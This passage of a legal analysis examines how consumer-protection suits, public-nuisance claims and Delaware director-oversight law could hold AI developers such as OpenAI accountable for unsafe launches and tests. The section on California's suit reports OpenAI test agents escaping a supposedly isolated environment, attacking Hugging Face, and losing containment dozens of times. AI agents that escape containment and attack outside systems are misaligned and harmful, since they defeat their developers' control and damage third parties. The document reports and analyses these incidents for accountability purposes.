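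Rite Aid paid no fine. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering money for consumers. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation when a company breaks an FTC order, so a first case mainly exposes the company to fines for later violations. Even that threat has limits, since the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had also violated an earlier order, from 2010, about protecting customers' data. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will learn whether the new programme would have worked.

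Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, saying the order burdened innovation. In 2026 the states led enforcement against AI developers.

### What a state has to prove

Federal law treats a practice as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test is close to Hand's formula, but the FTC can add up thousands of small injuries. A shopper whom Rite Aid's staff embarrassed in front of her children would struggle to find a lawyer for a negligence suit and might well lose the case. State consumer laws generally ban deceptive practices, and often unfair ones too.

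| | Negligence suit by an injured person | Consumer-protection suit by a state | Public-nuisance suit by a state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose injury | The claimant's own | Often nobody's in particular, if the practice was likely to mislead | A community's, including a threatened injury |
| Money | Compensation for the claimant | Penalties for each violation, and sometimes refunds or surrendered profits | Usually the cost of undoing the harm |
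| Court-ordered changes | Rare | Common | Common |

A state's greatest advantage over a private plaintiff is that it can win without proving that the product caused harm. A family suing over a death has to show that a chatbot helped to cause it, and the company can blame an earlier illness. A state that accuses the same company of deceptive advertising can succeed by showing that the advertisements were likely to mislead people about something important. It usually doesn't have to prove that anyone believed them.

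A state that sues for deception has to prove that the company misled people, which a family suing for negligence does not. A company that launches a dangerous product and says nothing about safety may be negligent, but it is harder to accuse of deception. Deception law is therefore most effective against companies that make promises about safety, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to make fewer promises instead of improving its tests.

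A public nuisance claim requires an injury to the public, and many private injuries do not necessarily amount to one. Oklahoma's highest court relied on limits like this in 2021 when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. Other states' courts have read nuisance law more broadly, so the outcome of a claim against an AI company could depend on the state.

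### Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of safety and disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida wants an injunction, damages, surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

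Much of the suit concerns advertising. In its *Complaint* (2026), the attorney general's office objects to campaigns that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and manage users' healthcare without disclosing that it makes mistakes. The office also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A court can test these claims comparatively easily by checking what OpenAI advertised against what it knew about the error rate. Altman's remark might count as ordinary sales talk, which the law tolerates, but advice on healthcare is more serious.

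Florida's negligence claim against OpenAI is an awkward one for a state to bring. The state asks the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But negligence requires damage, and Florida must show damage that it is entitled to sue for. It cites the death of Adam Raine, who lived in California and whose parents have their own suit. The shooting at Florida State University happened in the state, but the victims can also sue for themselves. These cases may help Florida prove that the danger was foreseeable, but its deception and nuisance claims look better suited to a public authority.

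Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and personally chose which features went into production. An executive can be liable for a company's wrong if he took part in it or directed it, but not merely because he runs the company. Evidence that Altman approved the features himself would therefore help tie him to the alleged wrong, though the state would still have to show what he knew about the dangers at the time.

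OpenAI first responded by moving the suit to federal court on July 2, arguing that one count depended on the federal rule about collecting data from children under 13, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and called the move "preposterous". Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The dispute over jurisdiction had taken up most of the summer, and the ruling did not decide anything about OpenAI's conduct.

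On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by endorsing such limits in public.

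That is a good line but a weak legal argument. Executives who call for a slower race usually want their rivals to slow down too. A penalty on only one firm leaves its rival free to rush, as in the two-firm example, so Altman could sincerely support a rule for everyone and still oppose an order against OpenAI alone. A county court would also have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail for models that don't exist yet. The request about minors is much easier to define and enforce.

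Uthmeier can also open a criminal investigation, which no private claimant can do. His office opened one into OpenAI in the spring, after prosecutors reviewed the Florida State gunman's chat logs.

### Eight more states, then Texas

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical, so the eight complaints are not eight independent investigations. They still increase the pressure on OpenAI, which now has to defend similar claims in nine state courts, and a loss in one would encourage the other states.

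The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They say its non-profit status, its unkept pledge to give safety research more computing power, and its app's age ratings gave a misleading impression. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and giving poor tax advice.

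OpenAI answered that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. All the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that it is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. OpenAI's answer matters more here than in a private suit over a past injury, because a judge asked to order changes will want to know what still needs changing.

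Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23 under its own deceptive-practices law. It wants OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). This would let an outsider stop a launch, and no other remedy in these suits would affect the decision to release a model so directly. It would also be hard to arrange, because independent experts are scarce. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, who brought the suit, was in a close race for the US Senate at the time. Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular company can help a campaign as well as the public, so the fact that a state has sued is poor evidence that its case is strong.

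### California and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. He already had some influence over OpenAI through conditions that he and Delaware's attorney general had attached to its 2025 restructuring.

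In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta relies on two state laws, one that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and one that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He rejects the idea of AI systems going rogue. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

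He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If he can prove this, the broken policies would be evidence of carelessness. If OpenAI also assured the public that it kept its tests under strict control, they would support the claim that it misled people.

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control might mean an agent attacking another company or one briefly reaching a website it should not have visited. The timing also matters, because only incidents before July could have warned OpenAI of the attack. Bonta complains that the company refused to give his investigators details of all the incidents and sent mostly public information and redacted messages. If so, OpenAI has made it harder to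 rule out that many of the incidents were serious and happened before July.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

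The point about other labs is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins. It may persuade a judge that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, but under *The T. J. Hooper* a whole industry can be careless. The argument also weakens OpenAI's defense in another way, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI can hardly say that the attack was unforeseeable.

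### Is a careless test a careless launch?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so OpenAI had not launched them in the usual sense. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. But a company has a duty of care even before it starts selling a product, and the Tempe crash also happened during a test.

Tests need different precautions from launches, though, which is a good reason not to treat a careless test exactly like a careless launch. To find out whether a model can hack into computers, a developer has to let it try, often without the safeguards that a released model would have. California criticises OpenAI for deliberately omitting or removing those safeguards during its experiments. That criticism alone is too broad, because a test with every safeguard on may show only that the safeguards work today. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI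 removed them without a secure enough environment or enough people watching. If courts punished the removal itself rather than the lack of security and supervision, developers would have a reason to test less and let their customers discover the dangers.

The available legal claims also differ, because strict product liability is difficult to apply to a model that nobody has bought. A deception claim would describe the harm to Hugging Face only indirectly, since the company lost control of its servers through an attack rather than by believing an advertisement. Public nuisance fits better if the danger extends to anyone with a computer on the internet, as Bonta argues. Hugging Face could sue for negligence over its own losses, but it might care more about settling quietly than about changing how OpenAI runs its tests.

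Careless testing belongs in the same category as careless launches, as long as courts apply the right test to each. They should judge a launch by whether the company tested enough beforehand, and a dangerous test by whether the company could contain what it was testing. A firm in a race may neglect both, since building a secure environment and waiting for test results take time.

### What the cases against Meta changed

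No court has found OpenAI liable in any of these state suits, so the litigation over Meta's social media platforms is the best guide to what the suits could achieve. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over design choices and deceptive statements that allegedly exposed children to harm, including sexual exploitation. The New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describe a two-phase trial in which a jury decided the consumer-protection claims and the penalties in March 2026 and a judge heard the nuisance claim in May.

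In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. In August the judge found that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. The second sum will fund mental health screening, treatment and education by the state over five years, and is not a fine or compensation. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares it to paying for an environmental clean-up. The two sums make up the $942 million total given in *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, a briefing on the case.

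These penalties depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Florida says that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT there. The maximum penalty would be $200 million if a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, and $20 billion if it counted one for each of two million users who saw a misleading claim. California's business-practices law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would pay at most $200,000 for 80 losses of control, counted once each. Bonta therefore has good reason to emphasise what the company told its many users about safety.

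Making a company give up its profits removes the reward for rushing only if the company is sure to be caught. In the two-firm example, rushing gains a firm 3. If the firm has an even chance of having to hand that 3 back, rushing still gains it 1.5 on average, so a court has to add penalties to make testing the better choice. It is also hard to tell which of OpenAI's profits, if any, came from one set of experiments.

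The New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month and to introduce warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. These changes apply only to children in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and it has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Nobody yet knows how well the changes would protect children.

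A much larger change came that same month, when Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenage social media addiction. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the payment equals roughly a month of sales. That is far more than any individual family could hope to win, though perhaps not enough on its own to make Meta redesign its products. The promised measures matter more, because they apply to future users and the states can go back to court if Meta doesn't follow them.

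The Associated Press noted that the settlement did not bind Meta's competitors and that Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. A company that has to accept a costly safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to accept it too. OpenAI also called for industry-wide standards in response to the October suits, but a court hearing a case against one developer cannot impose them on the others.

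## Can directors and officers be held responsible for weak oversight?

Most directors take no part in product launches, so an injured user would struggle to sue them over one, although Florida is suing Sam Altman personally. A company can, however, sue its own directors and officers if they neglect their duty of oversight, which requires them to set up and monitor a system that reports serious risks to them. The leading cases come from Delaware, where roughly two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, according to Meson, an in-house lawyer at a New York investment bank.

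### A duty to try

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a company that paid substantial fines after employees bribed doctors to use its products. Shareholders sued the directors, who had nothing to do with the bribes. The judge, William Allen, wrote in 1996 that directors must try in good faith to make sure an adequate reporting system exists. *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (Will, 2024) traces how the rule developed afterward. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

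Both routes require bad faith, which here means the directors knew they were not doing their job. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees broke federal banking rules, but the claim failed because the board had put real effort into a compliance programme. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. A board normally decides whether its company sues anyone, so the shareholder must first ask the board to act or show that a majority of directors could not decide impartially, perhaps because they would probably be liable themselves. Many claims fail at this point. The complaint must also give specific facts, which shareholders can look for by demanding some company records. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited these demands to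 formal papers such as minutes and board presentations, so shareholders may never find a warning emailed to an executive.

### Ice cream without safety reports

For two decades the duty seemed to have little force. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that killed three people in 2015. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment on poor terms.

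Inspectors had been finding problems since 2009, when they saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons in Texas. Blue Bell's own tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew, but according to the complaint they never told the board. The board's minutes from before the recall record only one discussion of food safety, in September 2014, when an executive told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it.

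The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, paid for audits and underwent regular government inspections. A lower court thought this was enough. The Supreme Court disagreed, because these arrangements showed only that managers were following routine rules, and none was designed to bring safety problems to the board. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made little but ice cream, yet the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it.

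The case still almost failed, because the shareholder needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes, and the lower court had counted only seven. The Supreme Court reached eight by adding a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him.

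*Marchand* demands less of directors than it seems to. The court let the shareholder continue the suit and gather evidence, but did not find that the directors had done anything wrong. It also stressed that it was considering whether the board had tried to set up a reporting system, not how well such a system had worked.

### Boeing's crashes and McDonald's officers

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let shareholders proceed with a claim against the company's directors that used both routes. According to Meson's summary of the ruling, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports before the first crash. Afterwards it failed to act on what Meson calls "an unmistakable warning".

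The parties settled that November. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to have an independent Aerospace Safety Committee oversee product safety, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to bar the chief executive from chairing the board.

In 2023 the Delaware court held for the first time that the duty of oversight covers officers too, according to Willkie's *2023 Delaware Year End Review* (2024). It did so in a case where McDonald's shareholders accused the company's officers of tolerating sexual harassment, some of it by the chief executive. An officer's duty is narrower than a director's and generally covers the part of the business the officer runs. That duty matters at an AI company because a head of safety or a chief risk officer will usually hear about a bad test result long before the board does.

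### What counts as a response

The case of TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, shows how much imperfection the law tolerates. In 2017 TransUnion agreed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, to change how it advertised and billed for its services. Its lawyers told the board that it could wait to carry out parts of the plan until the regulator approved them. The regulator never did, and in 2019 it warned that the company might be breaking the agreement. Among other problems, a heading on TransUnion's website was in 19.63-point type instead of the required 24-point.

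In *Red Flags Everywhere!*, the law firm MoFo cites the TransUnion case as a warning to directors who create a reporting system and then fail to follow up, but it omits that the directors won. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the claim because managers had kept the board informed and the board had overseen their attempts to comply. "Imperfect compliance is not bad faith," she wrote. Directors who respond slowly or make mistakes are usually protected as long as they act in good faith.

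Regions Bank's directors have fared worse so far, since a court has allowed a *Caremark* claim, which alleges failed oversight, to proceed against them. A former in-house lawyer sent the board a draft complaint about the bank's overdraft practices. Regions settled with the lawyer within two weeks but did not end the illegal practices until July 2021, ten months after the regulator formally demanded information about them. It later paid $191 million in refunds and penalties, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*.

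In *Brewer v. Turner* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let the claim against Regions' directors proceed. *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level "Red Flag"* (2025) explains that hiring outside lawyers to investigate did not automatically protect the directors when nobody fixed the problem in time. *Chancellor Rules Bank Directors Who Didn't Act on Illegal Overdraft Issue Face* (2025) reports that McCormick refused them an immediate appeal a month later. The case seems to differ from TransUnion because Regions' directors had a clear warning of illegality and allegedly let the practice continue, while TransUnion's directors were arguing with a regulator over details.

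### Boeing's second suit

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and never put them back, and nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the work. Shareholders sued the directors again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The decision is probably the best guide to how a Delaware court would treat an AI company with a safety committee and extensive paperwork.

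Boeing's board now discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders quoted reports from those meetings for 95 pages and argued that nearly every problem in them was a red flag. Zurn thought that accepting this argument would turn careful reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She held that a report is a red flag only if it shows directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and only if the danger is closely connected to the harm that followed. General reports about inexperienced workers and faulty parts did not qualify.

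That is a sensible answer to a complaint that treated everything as a warning, but it means that vague reports can leave directors safer than precise ones. The board had heard that aviation regulators were taking formal action against Boeing, but the shareholders could not show that it knew what the action was about. The shareholders suspected that some of it concerned missing records of removed parts, the same failing that had preceded the blowout. Managers had also told the directors that the problem of false or mistaken sign-offs on factory work had not meaningfully improved by 2023. Zurn saw this as a risk that managers were working on, so the board did not have to take it over.

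The shareholders also complained that Boeing had set production targets it could not meet safely, which is the closest the case comes to a rushed product launch. Zurn treated the targets as ordinary business decisions because the shareholders did not claim that the targets broke any law, and Boeing had sometimes postponed them. She contrasted Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to save money before an explosion killed 29 workers. An AI company that brings a launch forward to beat a rival would look much more like Boeing than Massey, unless the early launch was illegal and the directors knew it.

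### How the test would apply to an AI company

Meson bases his account of the duty on five rulings, which deal with bribery, banking rules, ice cream, aircraft and harassment. None concerns AI, so any application of the duty to an AI launch is a prediction.

Safety is plainly central to a company that sells little besides a chatbot, as it was to Blue Bell. It is less clearly central to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, though a court could still find that a failure in one major business threatened the whole company. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out that Delaware courts have never clearly defined which risks are "mission critical". For deployers, Meson suggests looking at the job the AI does. A bank that relies on AI to decide who gets a loan probably needs its board to oversee the system, but it is unlikely to need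 a board committee for a tool that summarises meetings.

The law does not prescribe what directors must read before a launch. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera recommends making a manager clearly responsible for each important system, reporting on it regularly to the board or a committee, and giving staff a reliable way to pass problems upward. His advice is mainly about AI that companies use to monitor themselves, such as fraud-detection software, but it suits product launches too. Before a major release, a sensible board would want to know which safety tests the product had failed, which were unfinished, whether any tester had objected, and which laws applied. A board that heard only about benchmark scores and user growth would be in much the same position as the Blue Bell directors who heard only about the good audit.

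Under Delaware law, directors may leave the decision to launch an AI product to the chief executive and do not have to understand how a language model works, but they must make a good-faith effort to ensure that serious problems will reach them. The law can therefore push a company to create a line of reporting to the board.

A warning is most useful to shareholders when it is specific, reaches the directors and points to something illegal. A memo from the company's lawyer saying that its app illegally collects children's data would probably be enough, but a tester's feeling that a model seems slightly off would not. Lawsuits can also serve as warnings, since the red flag at Regions was a draft complaint. OpenAI's directors almost certainly know what the states alleged in 2026, so if a similar failure later cost the company a great deal, shareholders would ask what the board had done about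 those allegations. The directors could point to the safeguards OpenAI says it has added, and under the TransUnion ruling a sincere effort might protect them even if the safeguards had failed.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also by Matera, describes a subtler warning, in which the monitoring itself seems to be failing. If a company's automated tests keep producing good results while user complaints pile up, directors who know about both have reason to doubt the tests. Directors who never learn of the complaints cannot be said to have consciously ignored them.

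The table applies the rulings to four imaginary boards of a chatbot company. In each case the product later costs the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

| What the directors did | Likely result | Closest ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set up no committee, schedule or reporting rule for safety, and heard only good news | The claim could go ahead | Blue Bell |
| Read detailed safety reports every month, then allowed a lawful launch after one week of testing | Dismissal | Boeing, 2026 |
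| Learned from a company lawyer that the chatbot was breaking a privacy law, ordered a review and left it running for a year | The claim could go ahead | Regions |
| Received the same warning and ordered a prompt fix that turned out to be incomplete | Dismissal | TransUnion |

The second board may well have been careless under Hand's formula. An injured user could still sue the company for negligence, but its shareholders would probably recover nothing from the directors.

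Officers are more exposed to liability than directors because they are closer to the product. Suppose a head of safety receives three written objections to a launch, withholds them and tells the board that testing went well. The officer, unlike the directors, could not claim to have seen no warning. Matera argues that officers must pass serious warnings upward, and Meson adds that a compliance chief cannot certify that a monitoring programme exists without checking that it works. Shareholders would still have to overcome the board's control over whether to sue the officer, however, and an impartial board may prefer not to sue its own executive.

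Meson argues that a board can create a liability problem "before the tool is ever turned on". The board's duty does begin that early, but a legal claim is hard to imagine unless the company later suffers a loss. He was also writing in June 2026, two months before Zurn dismissed the second Boeing suit. His advice is more useful as a guide to good management than as a forecast of who will have to pay.

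### Why carelessness is not enough

Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying for carelessness, and many charters do. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty, so shareholders have to show bad faith. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness, is not enough for an oversight claim. Officers have less protection, because a charter cannot excuse them from claims made on the company's behalf. In principle, an executive who was grossly careless about a launch could owe the company money even if the directors who trusted that executive did not.

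The case for protecting directors is reasonable. Most of them work part-time and depend on what managers tell them. If they had to pay whenever a risky product failed, few people would take the job, and those who did would approve very little. The drawback is that a board that makes only a weak effort at oversight faces almost no legal consequences.

### Lawful risks

Delaware courts are also willing to ask whether a board ignored lawbreaking, but they are reluctant to decide, after a disaster, how much business risk it should have accepted. After a major cyberattack on SolarWinds, a software company, shareholders accused its board of neglecting security. In 2022 the court accepted that cybersecurity is critical to such a business but dismissed the claim. It noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though it could imagine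 liability in an extreme case.

Harvard University's essay suggests that AI could be the extreme case the SolarWinds court imagined, because it might do so much damage. This is optimistic, since the court had in mind directors who acted in bad faith. Huge potential harm would not be enough without evidence that the directors had knowingly neglected it.

Shareholders can bring fewer oversight claims when there are fewer laws about AI safety. Blue Bell and Boeing, whose directors faced such claims, both operated under detailed safety regulations. If no law requires a developer to test for sycophancy, its directors break no law by launching without the test, even if a careful company would have run it. Each new safety law would therefore give shareholders another rule that they could accuse directors of ignoring.

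A company can break the law without breaking a rule specific to its product. Regions, for example, broke a general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive financial practices, not a detailed rule about its fees. State consumer-protection laws are similarly broad and already apply to chatbots. A court order is clearer still. If a company like Rite Aid had agreed under such an order to test its facial recognition software, directors who knew that it was not doing so would find it hard to call this a business risk.

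### Who gets the money

When shareholders win or settle a derivative suit, the money normally goes to the company, so the $237.5 million from the first Boeing suit went to Boeing. The families of the crash victims received compensation in other ways, including another $444.5 million that Boeing agreed to pay them in a 2025 deal with the Justice Department. Directors usually have insurance, which may cover much of a settlement.

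An oversight claim depends on harm to the company, not harm to the public. Suppose a chatbot injures a thousand people and none of them sues. The company has lost little, so its shareholders have little to recover. If the injured people sue and win $500 million, the shareholders can ask the directors to repay the company. The duty of oversight therefore adds to the pressure from other lawsuits but cannot replace those lawsuits.

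Holding directors responsible also depends on shareholders who want to sue. Google and Meta have many outside shareholders, including pension funds like those that sued Boeing's directors. A private company may have only its founders, its staff and a few large investors, who can complain to the board without going to court and may have wanted the early launch themselves. The law still applies to private companies. Blue Bell was private, as Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, and a single shareholder was enough to start that case.

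### The British alternative

British law sets a higher standard for directors than Delaware law does. Under the Companies Act 2006, a director must use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person doing the same job, and the company cannot excuse carelessness in advance. In theory, a board that allowed a reckless launch after a few minutes' discussion would be easier to sue in Britain.

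In practice, shareholders face a similar obstacle. The duty is again owed to the company, and a shareholder needs a court's permission to continue a suit on its behalf. In 2023 the High Court refused permission to ClientEarth, an environmental group that owned 27 shares in Shell and wanted to sue Shell's directors over their handling of climate risk. The judge was reluctant to interfere with how the directors had balanced competing business concerns, much as a Delaware judge would have been.

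In Britain, the government can also hold weak supervisors responsible without relying on shareholders, by asking a court to disqualify them from running companies for up to 15 years. In 1998 a judge disqualified three former directors of Barings, a bank that had collapsed because of losses hidden by one trader, Nick Leeson. The judge found them incompetent, though not dishonest, because they had failed to supervise him properly. Disqualification usually follows a company's collapse, so the directors of a rich AI developer are less likely to face it than those of a start-up that goes bankrupt after a bad launch.

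## How do other industries make someone sign for safety?

British courts disqualify weak directors only after something goes wrong. In finance, medicine and aviation, someone also has to take responsibility beforehand, by certifying accounts, accepting a written list of duties, testing a model that colleagues built, or approving a product for sale.

| Design | Who signs | What they must have checked | Who verifies it | If they were wrong |
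| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified accounts (US public companies) | The chief executive and the finance chief | The accounts and the controls behind them | Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Civil penalties, or prison for a knowingly false certificate |
| Senior Managers regime (UK finance) | Each senior manager | That their part of the firm follows the rules, so far as reasonable steps can ensure it | Two financial regulators | A fine or a ban |
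| Model validation (US banks) | Staff who did not build the model | Its design, data, results and limits | Internal auditors and bank examiners | The bank restricts or withdraws the model |
| Outside approval (drugs, high-risk devices, aircraft) | A government agency | The maker's trials or engineering evidence | The agency's staff, or company employees acting for it | Withdrawal or grounding, and lawsuits against the maker |

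### Chief executives who certify the accounts

The large American companies Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after accounting frauds that their leaders said they knew nothing about. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains that section 302 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports and vouch for its internal controls, the procedures that produce the figures. Section 906 requires a second certificate. Knowingly signing a false one carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20.

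The executives vouch for the accounts only to the best of their knowledge, but they also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. An executive can still plead ignorance of a fraud, but then has to explain why those controls did not reveal it.

Prosecutors have rarely won convictions for false certification. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive they charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They accused him of helping to invent as much as $2.7 billion of revenue, and one of his finance chiefs had already pleaded guilty to a false certification. In 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* points out that when juries did convict executives,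 such as WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers, a certification charge would probably have been one more guilty count. A prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false can usually prove fraud as well, so a certification charge adds little to the case.

The SEC can bring civil cases, which are easier to prove. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a case against a chief executive who allegedly signed the accounts and the certificate without reading either. She notes that the SEC could choose to bring the same charge in much less serious cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) finds the SEC's record disappointing and concludes that the certification rule has not met Congress's aims.

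Prosecutions are few, but the threat alone could still make executives careful. In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence crediting the Act was weak. Studies of how investors respond to certification disagree. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found that investors hardly reacted when the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts in the summer of 2002. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that share prices rose when banks certified their accounts, perhaps because outsiders find those accounts especially hard to judge.

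The evidence about the controls is better. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares could delay the Act's detailed review of internal controls, so Peter Iliev compared companies above and below that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the cost reduced the value of small firms. If the same is true of AI, the value of a chief executive's signature on a safety report will depend mostly on the testing behind it.

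### Managers with a written list of duties

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could escape blame because nobody could say who had been responsible for what. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, is meant to make those responsibilities clear in advance. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval to take the job and has a statement of responsibilities. Larger firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which exposes any gaps. Firms themselves certify each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

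A manager is liable only if the regulator shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that he or she did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulators before that part of the regime took effect.

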